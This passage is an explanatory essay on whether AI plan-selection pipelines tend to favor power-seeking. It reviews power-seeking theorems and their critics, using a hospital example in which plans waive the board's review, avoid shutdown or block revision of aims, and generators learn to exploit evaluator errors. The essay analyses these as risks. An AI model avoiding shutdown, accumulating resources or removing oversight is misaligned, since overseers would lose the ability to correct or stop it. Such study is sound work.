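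Bensinger's reasons concern the advantage, which probably grows as the task gets harder, while Turner's objection concerns the value of *g*, which we can't determine from facts about the task. They could both be right, since a type of plan that helps enormously may still make up a minority of the successful plans if the generator hardly ever proposes it.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, that performs this calculation physically. It has no mind and resets time with a probability that depends on what has happened. If it resets time 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favor of tails. Even with selection this strong, the result depends on how likely each outcome was to begin with. If the coin had originally landed tails only once in 10,000 tosses, the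 same settings would give tails only about a 1% chance.

### Generators trained on human plans

The main dispute in the comments on Bensinger's essay was over which plans a real generator is likely to propose. Bensinger accepts that a random draw is not a particularly good model of machine learning. But he thinks current methods are on track to produce systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like a random draw than like a civilization of brilliant humans. He argues that people feel comfortable with ambitious plans because the plans they encounter are weak or come from human brains, which share a psychology. He says AI systems lack that psychology and will not stay weak. He thinks this also applies to models that imitate people, because a system can model humans without being human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud.

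The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that any process for generating plans can be described as a random draw from some distribution. He argued that anyone drawing Bensinger's conclusion would have to say which distribution, and why it describes neural network training better than human learning. A commenter asked whether it wasn't enough that AI systems differ from people at all. Pope answered that people also learn differently from one another but don't all have fundamentally opposed aims, and that training on human data makes networks at least somewhat more human-like.

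Another participant described language models as distillations of human thought, which can absorb people's plans and value judgments along with their words. The participant thought this did not make the models safe by default but did give developers a good deal of control through their choice of training data. A critic responded that a system might contain a detailed model of humans but use a different part of itself to write plans.

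In a pipeline, training on human plans mainly affects *g*. Real project plans almost never involve killing the people who might object, so a generator that imitates them should rarely propose this, although the stories about AI in its training text might sometimes lead it to. But human plans often ask for contingency funds, long contracts and fewer approvals, so *g* could easily exceed 5% for plans like the hospital group's Plan 3. Human training data therefore seems to protect better against Bensinger's lethal plans than against a gradual accumulation of resources and access.

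Even the protection against extreme plans may not last when the task is very hard. With *g* at 0.1%, only about one candidate in 770 succeeds in the table's last case, so developers would have good reason to improve the generator. If they trained it on its own successful plans until it proposed power-seeking ones as often as they appeared among those successes, *g* would rise to 23%. A second round would raise it to 99% if the success rates stayed the same. On the moderately hard task, *g* would still be below 4% after two rounds. Real training would probably also improve the ordinary plans, which would slow the shift. Selection methods that stay close to human plans, covered in a later section, are meant to prevent this shift.

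### Predicted success and actual success

The shares in the table describe a plan drawn at random from those that would succeed. An evaluator can't draw from that group because it has to score plans before anyone carries them out. It bases its scores on predictions, and the usual selection rule picks the plan with the highest score.

Picking the plan with the highest predicted chance of success can favor power-seeking plans far more than the table suggests. Suppose that on the moderately hard task, every power-seeking plan has a 60% chance of success, every other plan has a 10% chance, and the evaluator's predictions are correct. The evaluator will then choose a power-seeking plan whenever a batch contains one. If 5% of candidates are power-seeking, a batch of 100 independent drafts will contain at least one such plan 99.4% of the time. If only 0.1% are, the figure is 9.5% for a batch of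 100 and 63% for a batch of 1,000.

The result changes if the ordinary plans vary in quality. Suppose their average chance of success is still 10%, but one in 20 has a 70% chance. A batch of 100 will almost always include one of these better plans, and the evaluator will prefer it to any power-seeking plan with a 60% chance. The evaluator's choice depends on the best available plan of each kind, which average success rates don't reveal. Asking for many varied drafts therefore also raises the chance of getting a good alternative to a plan like Plan 3.

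Prediction errors can raise or lower the power-seeking share of approved plans. Suppose that on the very hard task the evaluator approves every plan that would succeed but also mistakenly approves 2% of those that would fail. Nearly all the ordinary plans would fail, so the evaluator mistakenly approves many of them. With *g* at 5%, power-seeking plans make up 44% of the approved plans, compared with 94% of the plans that would succeed. Fewer than half of the approved plans would work.

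Other errors favor power-seeking plans. An evaluator might give a plan credit for the resources it gathers while overlooking the opposition it would provoke. If developers then train the generator on the evaluator's scores, the generator may learn to exploit such mistakes. Ngo described a version of this problem in the conversation that Soares moderated. When people improve a planner by giving feedback on its plans, it may learn to make plans that get good feedback but aren't good.

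Yudkowsky replied that solving this problem would not be enough, because a planner that did exactly what people asked would still select plans for their outcomes. The figures for the very hard task are consistent with this, since the power-seeking share of approved plans would rise from 44% to 94% if the evaluator stopped approving plans that would fail.

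## Theorems on what most scoring criteria select

The last section compared plans for achieving a given goal. Premise 1 is that the same kinds of step help with many different goals. Testing it requires a theorem in which the environment is fixed and the goal varies.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in certain environments, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are best for most goals a system could have. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to systems that don't always pick the best option. Neither paper discusses pipelines, but the mathematics requires only options, scores and a rule for choosing, so it can describe a pipeline as well as an agent.

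### Plans and criteria in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy assigns an action to each state. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards it is expected to collect, with the reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. An optimal policy has the highest possible value.

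In pipeline terms, a policy is a plan, the reward function is the evaluator's criterion, and an optimal policy is the plan chosen when the selection rule takes the highest-scoring one. The criterion must be outcome-based, since it scores only the states that a plan leads to. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the thesis that reprints both papers, similarly describes an AI that carries out whichever plan scores highly under its objective. It argues that the vast majority of objectives give higher scores to plans that avoid shutdown.

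The main example in the 2019 paper is a very small environment. From the starting point, the system can shut down permanently or enter a room on the left or right, and it can never go back. Each room has an upper and a lower state. In the right room, the system can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state indefinitely, but it has to leave the upper state after one step.

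### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues measure the power that a state provides by asking how well the best plan from that state would do, averaged over many criteria *R*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [BestValue(*R*, *s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

BestValue is the value of an optimal policy that starts in state *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the score for already being in *s*, which no plan can change. The remaining scores have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their weighted sum into a weighted average, on the same scale as the scores.

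Suppose each state's score is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A system that has shut down stays in one state forever, and that state's score is 1/2 on average, so the system's POWER is 1/2. A system in the right room can settle in whichever of the two states scores higher. The higher score is 2/3 on average, so the system's POWER is 2/3.

The lower state of the left room has intermediate POWER. From there, the system can be in the better of the two states on every other step but must be in the lower state on the steps between. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls toward 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

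Each extra option raises POWER by less than the one before. With *n* lasting states available, each one step away, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). A third option raises it from 2/3 to 3/4, while a tenth raises it only from 0.90 to about 0.91.

POWER assumes that the system always finds the best plan, so it can overstate what a real system is able to do. Some choice of numbers will win the lottery, but few people would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win it. An appendix to the paper offers a variant that uses the best plan the system knows. In a pipeline, this variant would depend on the generator, because spare computing or standing access improves a plan's score only if the plan uses it.

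The figures also depend on which criteria are averaged. If the only criterion rewards being shut down, shutdown has the most POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say that one state has more POWER than another for most criteria, without first deciding how likely each criterion is.

### What "most criteria" means

They solved this by comparing each criterion with its rearrangements. The orbit of a criterion is the set of all criteria obtained by swapping which states get which scores.

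Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player survives and ends up with a cherry, or the player survives and ends up with an apple. If the three scores are 10, 5 and 0, the orbit has six members.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
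| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best for four of the six. Any other three different scores would give the same result, because the count depends only on their order.

In general, most criteria favor option B over option A if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favor B as strictly favor A. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows an even split and ignores indifferent members. But it has to hold in every orbit, so choosing different starting scores can't overturn it.

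### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 in the 2019 paper compares two actions in the same state. Each action makes a set of futures possible, and the paper describes a future by how often the system visits each state, with later visits discounted. One action's set contains a copy of the other's if swapping certain pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one. In the example, the right room's futures contain a copy of the left room's, because the system can do everything on the right that it can do on the left.

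The proposition's second condition is that no third action leads to any of the states involved. Otherwise, swapping the states' scores could also change the third action's value. If both conditions hold, the action with the larger set is optimal for most criteria at every discount rate. It also tends to lead to more POWER, as long as the system can't return to its starting point after taking the other action.

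The proof pairs each criterion that strictly favors left with one that favors right by swapping the scores of the two rooms. For example, if a criterion gives both states in the left room a score of 1 and everything else 0, its best plan goes left. After the swap, the best plan goes right. No two criteria have the same partner, so in each orbit at least as many criteria favor right as strictly favor left.

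Some criteria favor right both before and after the swap, which gives right an advantage. Suppose the upper state on the right scores 10, the lower state on the left scores 7, and the others score 0. A plan that goes right can collect 10 at every step, while one that goes left can collect at most 7. After the swap, the upper state on the left scores 10 and the lower state on the right scores 7. The system can't stay in the upper state on the left, so a plan that goes left averages only about 5 per step in the long run. That is less than the 7 available on the right, so going right is still better if later rewards count heavily.

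The winning plan goes right because, for most criteria, the best place to end up is more likely to be on the right. It gets no credit for options it never uses. A plan can therefore pass through a state with high POWER even though neither the criterion nor any component assigns value to power.

Keeping options open can also be harmless or even desirable. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to do it.

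### Long-run outcomes and shutdown

Few real environments contain the exact copies that Proposition 6.9 requires. Theorem 6.13 covers more cases because it uses only the long-run average reward per step, which ignores how the system reaches its final pattern of behavior and how long that takes.

In the two-room example, five long-run patterns can each be best for some criterion. The system can stay shut down, stay in the lower state on the left, alternate between the two states on the left, or stay in either of the two states on the right. The theorem compares two groups of patterns. If the larger group contains a copy of the smaller, and neither shares any states with the other patterns that could be best, then for most criteria the best pattern is in the larger group rather than the smaller.

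If the system could come to rest in more than one state, most criteria therefore favor ending up somewhere other than a given one of those states. Shutdown is one of these states, and the system can never leave it, so most criteria favor avoiding it altogether. In the two-room example, with independent uniform scores, shutdown gives the best long-run average about 24% of the time.

In the full game of Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Most scoring criteria therefore favor staying alive, although few resemble the game's real scoring system.

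The theorem is about where the system ends up, not the route it takes. A robot might pass through the center of a room many times even if few criteria favor stopping there for good. The theorem applies most directly to irreversible choices in which each branch leads to its own set of outcomes. Waiving the hospital group's review could be such a choice if the board can't stop the work later.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that their paper offers no extended argument for the inference from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. The theorems therefore bear most directly on preserving options,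 one of the three kinds of convergent instrumental step. They cover removing obstacles only when the obstacle would cut off further choices, as a shutdown would.

### When more power does not mean a better score

An action can lead to more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most criteria. The 2019 paper gives an example with uniform random scores and γ close to 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, which gives access to three lasting outcomes. Another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, which gives access to only two of those three. The first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

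This happens because one of the two shared outcomes is the best of the three in two-thirds of cases, and going through the more powerful state is then a detour. POWER measures how good the best available outcome is on average, whereas a rule that picks the best plan is affected by any difference in score, however small. The catalog job was similar because Plan 2's extra resources lowered its score.

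*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds a more general limit. It models choices as decision trees and scores only their final outcomes, which is closer to how an evaluator would score a plan. If one set of prospects contains a relabeled copy of another, an agent with randomly generated goals is at least as likely to choose the first set as the second. It isn't always more likely to do so, because the extra prospects may matter only to agents that would have chosen the first set anyway.

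Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. A version of the proof with three outcomes shows why. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, while the other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

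| Criterion | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One outcome scores 1, two score 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Every criterion in the first row's orbit favors the branch that rules out an outcome, and every criterion in the second row's orbit favors the branch that raises the chance of one, so neither branch is favored by "most criteria". An evaluator that scores plans mainly on avoiding one disaster would favor different kinds of power from one that scores them on achieving one specific result.

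This problem disappears when one option offers absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other option could score higher on any criterion. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. The theorems predict much less in a world with many rivals, where gaining power is risky and rules out other options. A hospital database project operates in that kind of world.

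### Selection rules that do not take the best

Real pipelines don't always find or choose the best plan. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A selection process is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some way of swapping scores turns every criterion under which it favors A into one under which it favors B.

Sometimes several swaps will do this. Theorem 3.6 applies when there are *n* such swaps, all the resulting criteria are allowed, and no two swaps ever produce the same criterion. Then, in each orbit, at least *n* times as many criteria lead the process to favor B as to favor A.

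The proof is by counting. Suppose the process favors A under *m* members of an orbit. Applying one swap to all of them gives *m* different criteria under which it favors B. Each of the other swaps gives another *m*, and none of these overlap, so the process favors B under at least *n* × *m* criteria.

In the Pac-Man table, A is death and B is survival. Two criteria make death the best outcome. Swapping the scores of death and the cherry in those criteria gives two that favor the cherry, and swapping the scores of death and the apple gives two that favor the apple. Here *m* and *n* are both 2, and the swaps produce all four criteria that favor survival. By the same reasoning, if one branch offers 500 copies of the outcomes on another, at least 500 times as many criteria in each orbit favor the first branch as favor the second.

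Proposition A.11 lists selection rules that have this tendency. It requires the larger set of options to contain *n* copies of the smaller, with swaps that leave the complete list of options unchanged. The rules include:

- **Maximizing**, which picks the option with the highest expected score.
- **Satisficing**, which picks at random among all options that score above a threshold.
- **Boltzmann choice**, which can pick any option but makes higher-scoring ones exponentially more likely.
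- **Best-of-*k***, which draws *k* options at random and keeps the best.

The proposition also covers quantilizers, which a later section discusses, for the case in which they draw from all options equally.

With scores of 10, 5 and 0 and a temperature of 1, Boltzmann choice picks survival with a probability of 0.7% when death scores highest, 99.3% when death is in the middle, and more than 99.9% when death scores lowest. With satisficing at a threshold of 3, only the survival outcomes pass in two of the six orderings, so survival is certain. In the other four, death and one survival outcome both pass, and each has an even chance. Orderings that favor survival still outnumber those that favor death, because no ordering makes death more likely than survival.

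The list also includes a rule that picks the option with the lowest score. An evaluator that always chose the worst plan would therefore also avoid death for four of the six criteria. The tendency arises because there are more ways to survive than to die and the rule treats outcomes alike except for their scores, not because the evaluator chooses well. Theorem A.13 extends the result to any rule that depends only on the expected scores of the options.

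These results don't cover some selection processes, such as Turner and Tadepalli's example of a "stubborn" process that makes the same choice whatever the scores are. The oversight evaluator's veto in the hospital example works similarly.

What most criteria favor also depends on whether they score actions or outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that four of them lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe. Most criteria that score the first action itself will favor a fatal one, because four of the five are fatal. Most criteria that score the final outcome will favor climbing down, because a player who survives can reach more outcomes. A later section therefore covers criteria that score a plan's steps.

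### Capability and retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli used the same game to argue that better learning algorithms are easier to retarget. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too little to learn how to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms does not change its behavior.

They contrast it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The trained player stays where it is if a key in the first room is worth more than a sword elsewhere, but leaves to get the sword if the two values are swapped. An algorithm that can explore the whole level can respond to even more such changes. They speculate that learning and planning methods are often impressive because people can redirect them from one outcome to another.

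The comparison suggests that a weak plan generator can hide the tendency in a pipeline, because no scoring criterion can select a plan that the generator never drafts. A better generator would draft more kinds of plan, which would make the pipeline more useful but also make the theorems more relevant to it.

### Best-of-*k* as a small pipeline

Best-of-*k* has the form of a simple pipeline, in which a generator draws *k* drafts, an evaluator scores them, and a selection rule keeps the best. Turner and Tadepalli don't describe it this way, so applying their result to pipelines is an inference from their work.

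Suppose there are three possible plans, one that ends with the system shut down and two that end with it still running. The generator draws two drafts independently, and each draft is equally likely to be any of the three plans. It can draw the same plan twice, so there are nine equally likely ordered pairs.

If shutdown ranks first, the pipeline picks it whenever at least one draft is the shutdown plan. This happens in five of the nine pairs, so the probability of survival is 4/9. If shutdown ranks second, the pipeline picks it only when at least one draft is the shutdown plan and neither is the top plan. This happens in three pairs, so the probability of survival is 6/9. If shutdown ranks last, the pipeline picks it only when both drafts are the shutdown plan. This happens in one pair, so the probability of survival is 8/9.

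Each rank accounts for two of the six possible orderings. The pipeline therefore favors survival in four of the six, as Proposition A.11 predicts. Drawing more drafts makes the result for each ordering more extreme, as the table shows.

| Drafts | Survival if shutdown ranks first | Survival if it ranks second | Survival if it ranks last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
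| 2 | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% | 99.6% | 67% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | More than 99.9% | 67% |

The average chance of survival stays at two in three however strong the selection is. A single blind draw gives the same chance, because two of the three plans involve survival. The tendency here comes entirely from the number of options. Stronger selection makes the pipeline follow its criterion more closely, which reduces the chance of survival when the criterion ranks shutdown first.

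### What carries over to a real pipeline

Many selection rules can produce a tendency to keep options open, even without perfect optimization. These include some rules that people might choose because they seem moderate. Replacing "take the best plan" with "take any plan above a threshold" is not enough to avoid the theorems' conclusions. But the best-of-*k* result depends on three assumptions that real pipelines rarely meet.

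One assumption is that the generator draws every option equally often. Suppose instead that 80% of its drafts accept shutdown and 10% lead to each of the two survival outcomes. With two drafts, the probability of survival is 4% if the evaluator ranks shutdown first, 20% if second and 36% if last. The average is 20%, the same as for a single draft, and survival is less likely than shutdown under every ordering.

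With ten drafts from the same generator, the average chance of survival rises to 51%, and the pipeline again favors survival in four of the six orderings. So when draws are unequal, the number of drafts affects the average, because a larger batch gives rare plans more chances to appear. A generator trained on cautious human plans could limit the tendency when it writes a few drafts but not when it writes many. More drafts can also lower the average. If only 10% of drafts accept shutdown, it falls from 90% with one or two drafts to 78% with ten.

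The theorems also assume that one set of options contains relabeled copies of another. In practice, gaining resources takes time and money, so the outcomes it makes possible may come later or cost more. Some steps that gain resources also close off options. For instance, Plan 2's supplier contracts make the database project more likely to succeed, but they commit the hospital group for three years. The count can also depend on how someone describes the environment. Thorstad observes that replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states would reverse the result. The next section examines this objection.

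The remaining assumption is that the criterion can vary freely. Suppose the hospital group's evaluator gives a plan 100 points if the records move on time and 0 if they don't, whether or not the board can still stop the work. There are four possible outcomes, two scoring 100 and two scoring 0, so the orbit contains six criteria. One is the managers' own, another rewards leaving the records where they are, and a third rewards taking away the board's power whatever happens to the records. All six count equally in the theorems, although the managers would use only one.

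Turner has since become much more critical of the early results. In a note added in May 2023 to the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he calls them technically correct in their narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His main objection is that they give reward functions an unrealistic role in training, and he says the work on retargetability treats reward functions more realistically. That objection has less force here because an evaluator in a pipeline does use its criterion to choose among plans, but it is still unclear which criteria people would give the evaluator.

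## Whether the theorems apply to criteria people actually use

The managers of the hospital group score plans by a single criterion, which they wrote for a purpose. The theorems cover all the rearrangements of a criterion, most of which nobody would write. Critics have asked what the theorems imply about real systems, but they have usually considered a single agent.

### An agent with random desires

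In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by asking what a rational agent would choose if we knew nothing about what it wants. Gallow gives each possible world, meaning each complete way things could turn out, a random score for how well it satisfies the agent. Before the draw, every world has the same expected score, the distribution is symmetric around that score, and the scores of different worlds are independent. Once the scores are drawn, the agent takes the act with the highest expected score. In a pipeline, this would amount to drawing the evaluator's criterion at random.

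Under these conditions, for any two acts A and B, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, even if A would gain it a fortune and B would not. This is because reflecting each number around the average turns any set of numbers that favors A into an equally likely set that favors B.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to have the highest expected score. If the worlds' scores also follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, the agent is more likely to choose acts with more predictable outcomes. An act's expected score is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averaging makes extreme scores rarer. Suppose one act leads to a known world, a second to either of two equally likely worlds, and a third to any of four equally likely worlds, with no world in common. The first act has a 38% chance of being the best, the second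 33% and the third 29%. The first is also the most likely to be the worst, because its expected score varies the most.

Gallow doubts that this bias favors the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own intelligence can't easily predict what it will choose afterwards, so the improvement may leave more to chance. A plan to eliminate humanity may also leave more to chance, because it depends on how people respond.

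The model also produces a bias toward preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two possible worlds, while changing them gives it a third world. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best in two cases out of three. A pipeline has a similar reason to favor plans that stop the managers from revising a project's aims halfway through, since such plans tend to serve the present aims better.

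The remaining bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. Gallow distinguishes this from a bias toward survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If its desires are random, it will probably play, because playing leads to more possible choices.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. If an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would delay the delivery. Similarly, the extra resources in Plan 2 didn't help enough with the catalog to justify acquiring them.

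### Comparing whole plans

Gallow illustrates the bias toward later choices with a game in which an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and the agent must take one by the last day, an agent that commits to a complete plan at the start has ten plans to compare, one for each prize. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but nine of the ten begin by waiting, so it waits on the first day 90% of the time. This agent's bias arises only because more plans begin by waiting than by taking the first prize.

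An evaluator is in a similar position because it scores complete plans, but it scores only the plans that the generator drafts, not all possible plans. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts acquire extra resources, and each draft's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. There is then a 30% chance that one of those 30 scores highest. Under random criteria of this kind, the evaluator selects power-seeking plans as often as the generator proposes them. If a pipeline selects them more often than that, the cause must be what the criterion rewards.

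A commenter on an online version of Gallow's paper argued that comparing two particular plans is the wrong test. In the commenter's example, 1,000 numbers describe a world, and an agent has a million steps to change them. An ordinary step changes one number by 0.01, but if the agent spends a step improving its technology, each later step can change a number by 0.1. Given one particular plan of small changes and one that starts with the improvement, each may be equally likely to be the better of the two. But the best plan overall could still start with the improvement for nearly every set of desires. The number of available actions stays the same, so Gallow's bias toward more choices can't explain this.

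Gallow, responding to an earlier version of the example, was unsure which plans random desires would favor. Plans that lead to more choices are more numerous, but they may also leave more to chance.

A smaller version shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the world is a single number that starts at 0, and the agent has ten steps. The criterion rewards finishing close to a target, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The agent can get at most 0.1 from the start without the improvement, and at most 0.9 with it. The best plan includes the improvement for about nine targets in ten.

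The improvement helps because the criterion gives similar outcomes similar scores, which Gallow's third condition rules out. If every complete history had its own independent score, each plan would be equally likely to be best, and greater control would bring no advantage. Other commenters thought this condition was unrealistic because agents would usually value similar worlds similarly.

Criteria that people write are much closer to the commenter's model. The hospital group's criterion gives 100 points to every history in which the records arrive on time, however they get there. Steps that give the system more control can raise the chance of success under such a criterion. The commenter's example doesn't show how often those steps are worth taking, because it has no rivals and getting better technology takes only one step.

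### Usefulness and pursuit

Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's wording combines, that power would help agents achieve many different goals and that many agents will pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly points out that becoming a billionaire would help with most people's goals, but few people try, because it would take a lot of time and they would probably fail.

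A person can recognize that a step would be useful and still decide against it. The gap between recognizing usefulness and acting on it is much smaller in a system that selects plans for predicted success. The hospital group's evaluator counts a step's usefulness directly in the plan's score. It also counts the drawbacks Gallow describes, but the scruples Thorstad describes affect the choice only if someone has written them into the criterion or if the evaluator applies them without being told to.

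A language model might notice harms that its evaluation criterion leaves out. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This suggests that a model can recognize an extreme harm when asked about it directly. But waiving a project review is a much less obvious harm, and a model asked only to estimate a plan's chance of success has no reason to mention it.

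Thorstad also argues that arguments for catastrophe need a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Selecting plans for success doesn't establish this. Plan 3 already has a 0.96 chance of success, so a further step could add at most 4 units to its score, and the evaluator would reject any step whose drawbacks subtracted more than that. But this limit applies only to drawbacks the criterion counts. If the criterion leaves out harm to other people, a drastic step with no counted drawbacks could win by raising the chance of success by half a percentage point.

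### Things the criterion does not value

The theorems about keeping options open show little about resources. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) examines an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources directly. In this model, the world consists of separate regions, and an agent moves resources among them to get the highest total score.

An agent can take resources from a region without being hostile to anyone living there. If it is indifferent to what happens in the region, it will take them whenever it can use them to gain more elsewhere. If it cares about the region, but the region's score can vary by no more than *c*, it will still take them whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*.

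Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since agents readily destroy things they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans. The interesting question is how agents that do care about people would behave. In the model, that depends on the weights assigned to the regions, and designers could simply give a large weight to the region where people live.

For a pipeline, this reply puts the burden on whoever writes the criterion. The hospital group's criterion assigns no value to the board's power to stop the work, so the evaluator will favor a plan that gives up that power for any gain, however small. The managers could fix this by assigning the power a value greater than 4 units, but only if they thought of it. They would also have to think of everything else a plan might use up, such as the time of staff in other departments or the hospitals' freedom to change suppliers.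 Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result therefore applies to ordinary criteria that leave out something people value.

### Counting the ways to be shut down

Thorstad's objection about shutdown concerns how the theorems count outcomes. They represent shutdown as a single state, which makes it unlikely to be the best of many. Suppose there are three other final outcomes, and all the scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Shutdown will be best 25% of the time. If we replace it with a group of 97 harmless states that the system can move among but never leave, one of them will be best 97% of the time.

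Thorstad calls this network Dreamland and imagines that the system only counts sheep there. If the theorems' reasoning is sound, designers can easily solve the problem by giving dangerous systems a Dreamland to enter. If a sophisticated system would instead see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, we can infer little about its choices from the number of states there, or from the fact that shutdown is a single state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer.

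The hospital group's evaluator awards nothing if the records fail to arrive, whether there is one way to be shut down or 10,000, so adding a Dreamland would not change its ranking of the plans. It favors avoiding an early halt because a halt means failure, a reason that doesn't depend on counting outcomes. Once the records have arrived, its criterion gives the same score whether or not the system keeps running, whereas the theorems imply that most criteria favor staying on.

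A reviewer of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* objected that a Markov decision process treats the world as one undivided state, which makes it hard to describe resources or competition for them. The reviewer suggested another explanation of why power is useful. In a strategy game, a player can eventually build or destroy almost anything, but doing so uses resources, so a few resource totals determine most of what the player can do later. The reviewer proposed that in the real world, too, only a few nearby things have much influence on distant ones, so anyone trying to affect distant things has to compete for control of those few.

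Turner agreed with the criticism. If the reviewer is right, premise 1 could rest on facts about how projects work, without any assumption about random criteria. Most hospital projects need money, staff time, access to computer systems and approval, so plans that secure these things could succeed more often at many tasks. The reviewer offered this as an intuition, without proof.

### Power that helps under every criterion

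The limit Tarsney proved on measures of power matters less to the hospital managers, who know the criterion and can calculate the scores, than to an auditor who wants one test of power for many pipelines. No such test could predict, for every evaluator, which plans it would prefer.

Some increases in power do help under every criterion that isn't indifferent among the outcomes. Suppose a system can make any one of three outcomes 50% likely and the others 25% each. With extra resources, it can make any one of them 80% likely and the others 10% each. The extra resources let it achieve a higher expected score unless the criterion scores all three outcomes equally. Tarsney proves that this holds whenever one position extends what an agent can do from another position in every direction.

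He also shows that an agent would accept some risk to gain this kind of power. The table gives the highest chance of a worthless outcome that an evaluator in this example would accept.

| Criterion | To reach 80% control | To reach absolute power |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome scores 1, two score 0 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Two outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 17% | 25% |

The closer a system can get to absolute power, the more risk is worth taking to get there, so Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of getting close to it. Seeking power is less attractive when an agent's prospects are already good. Plan 1 gives the hospital managers an 80% chance of success, so even power that guaranteed success would be worth at most a 20% risk of failure.

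In Tarsney's sense of power, one person can have more without others having less. He imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer to one another, one person's gain in power comes at least partly from others' loss. In the hospital example, spare computing capacity may not reduce the board's control, but waiving the review gives the system more control by reducing the board's.

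### From most criteria to designed ones

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what optimal policies tend to do seems to depend on prior beliefs about the reward function. Counting every member of an orbit equally ignores those beliefs. If the managers are 99% likely to use the criterion they intend, knowing which plans rank highest under the other criteria in its orbit barely helps us predict which plan will win.

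Thorstad considers two ways to interpret a claim about most criteria. If the claim is about a particular system, it has no bearing on behavior, because the system acts on its own criterion and not on rearrangements of it. If the claim is that designers could easily have produced one of the other criteria, someone needs to show that they could have.

Thorstad describes a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but that doesn't show the person was close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of ways to rearrange the values that favor a crime, without making the person any more likely to commit one.

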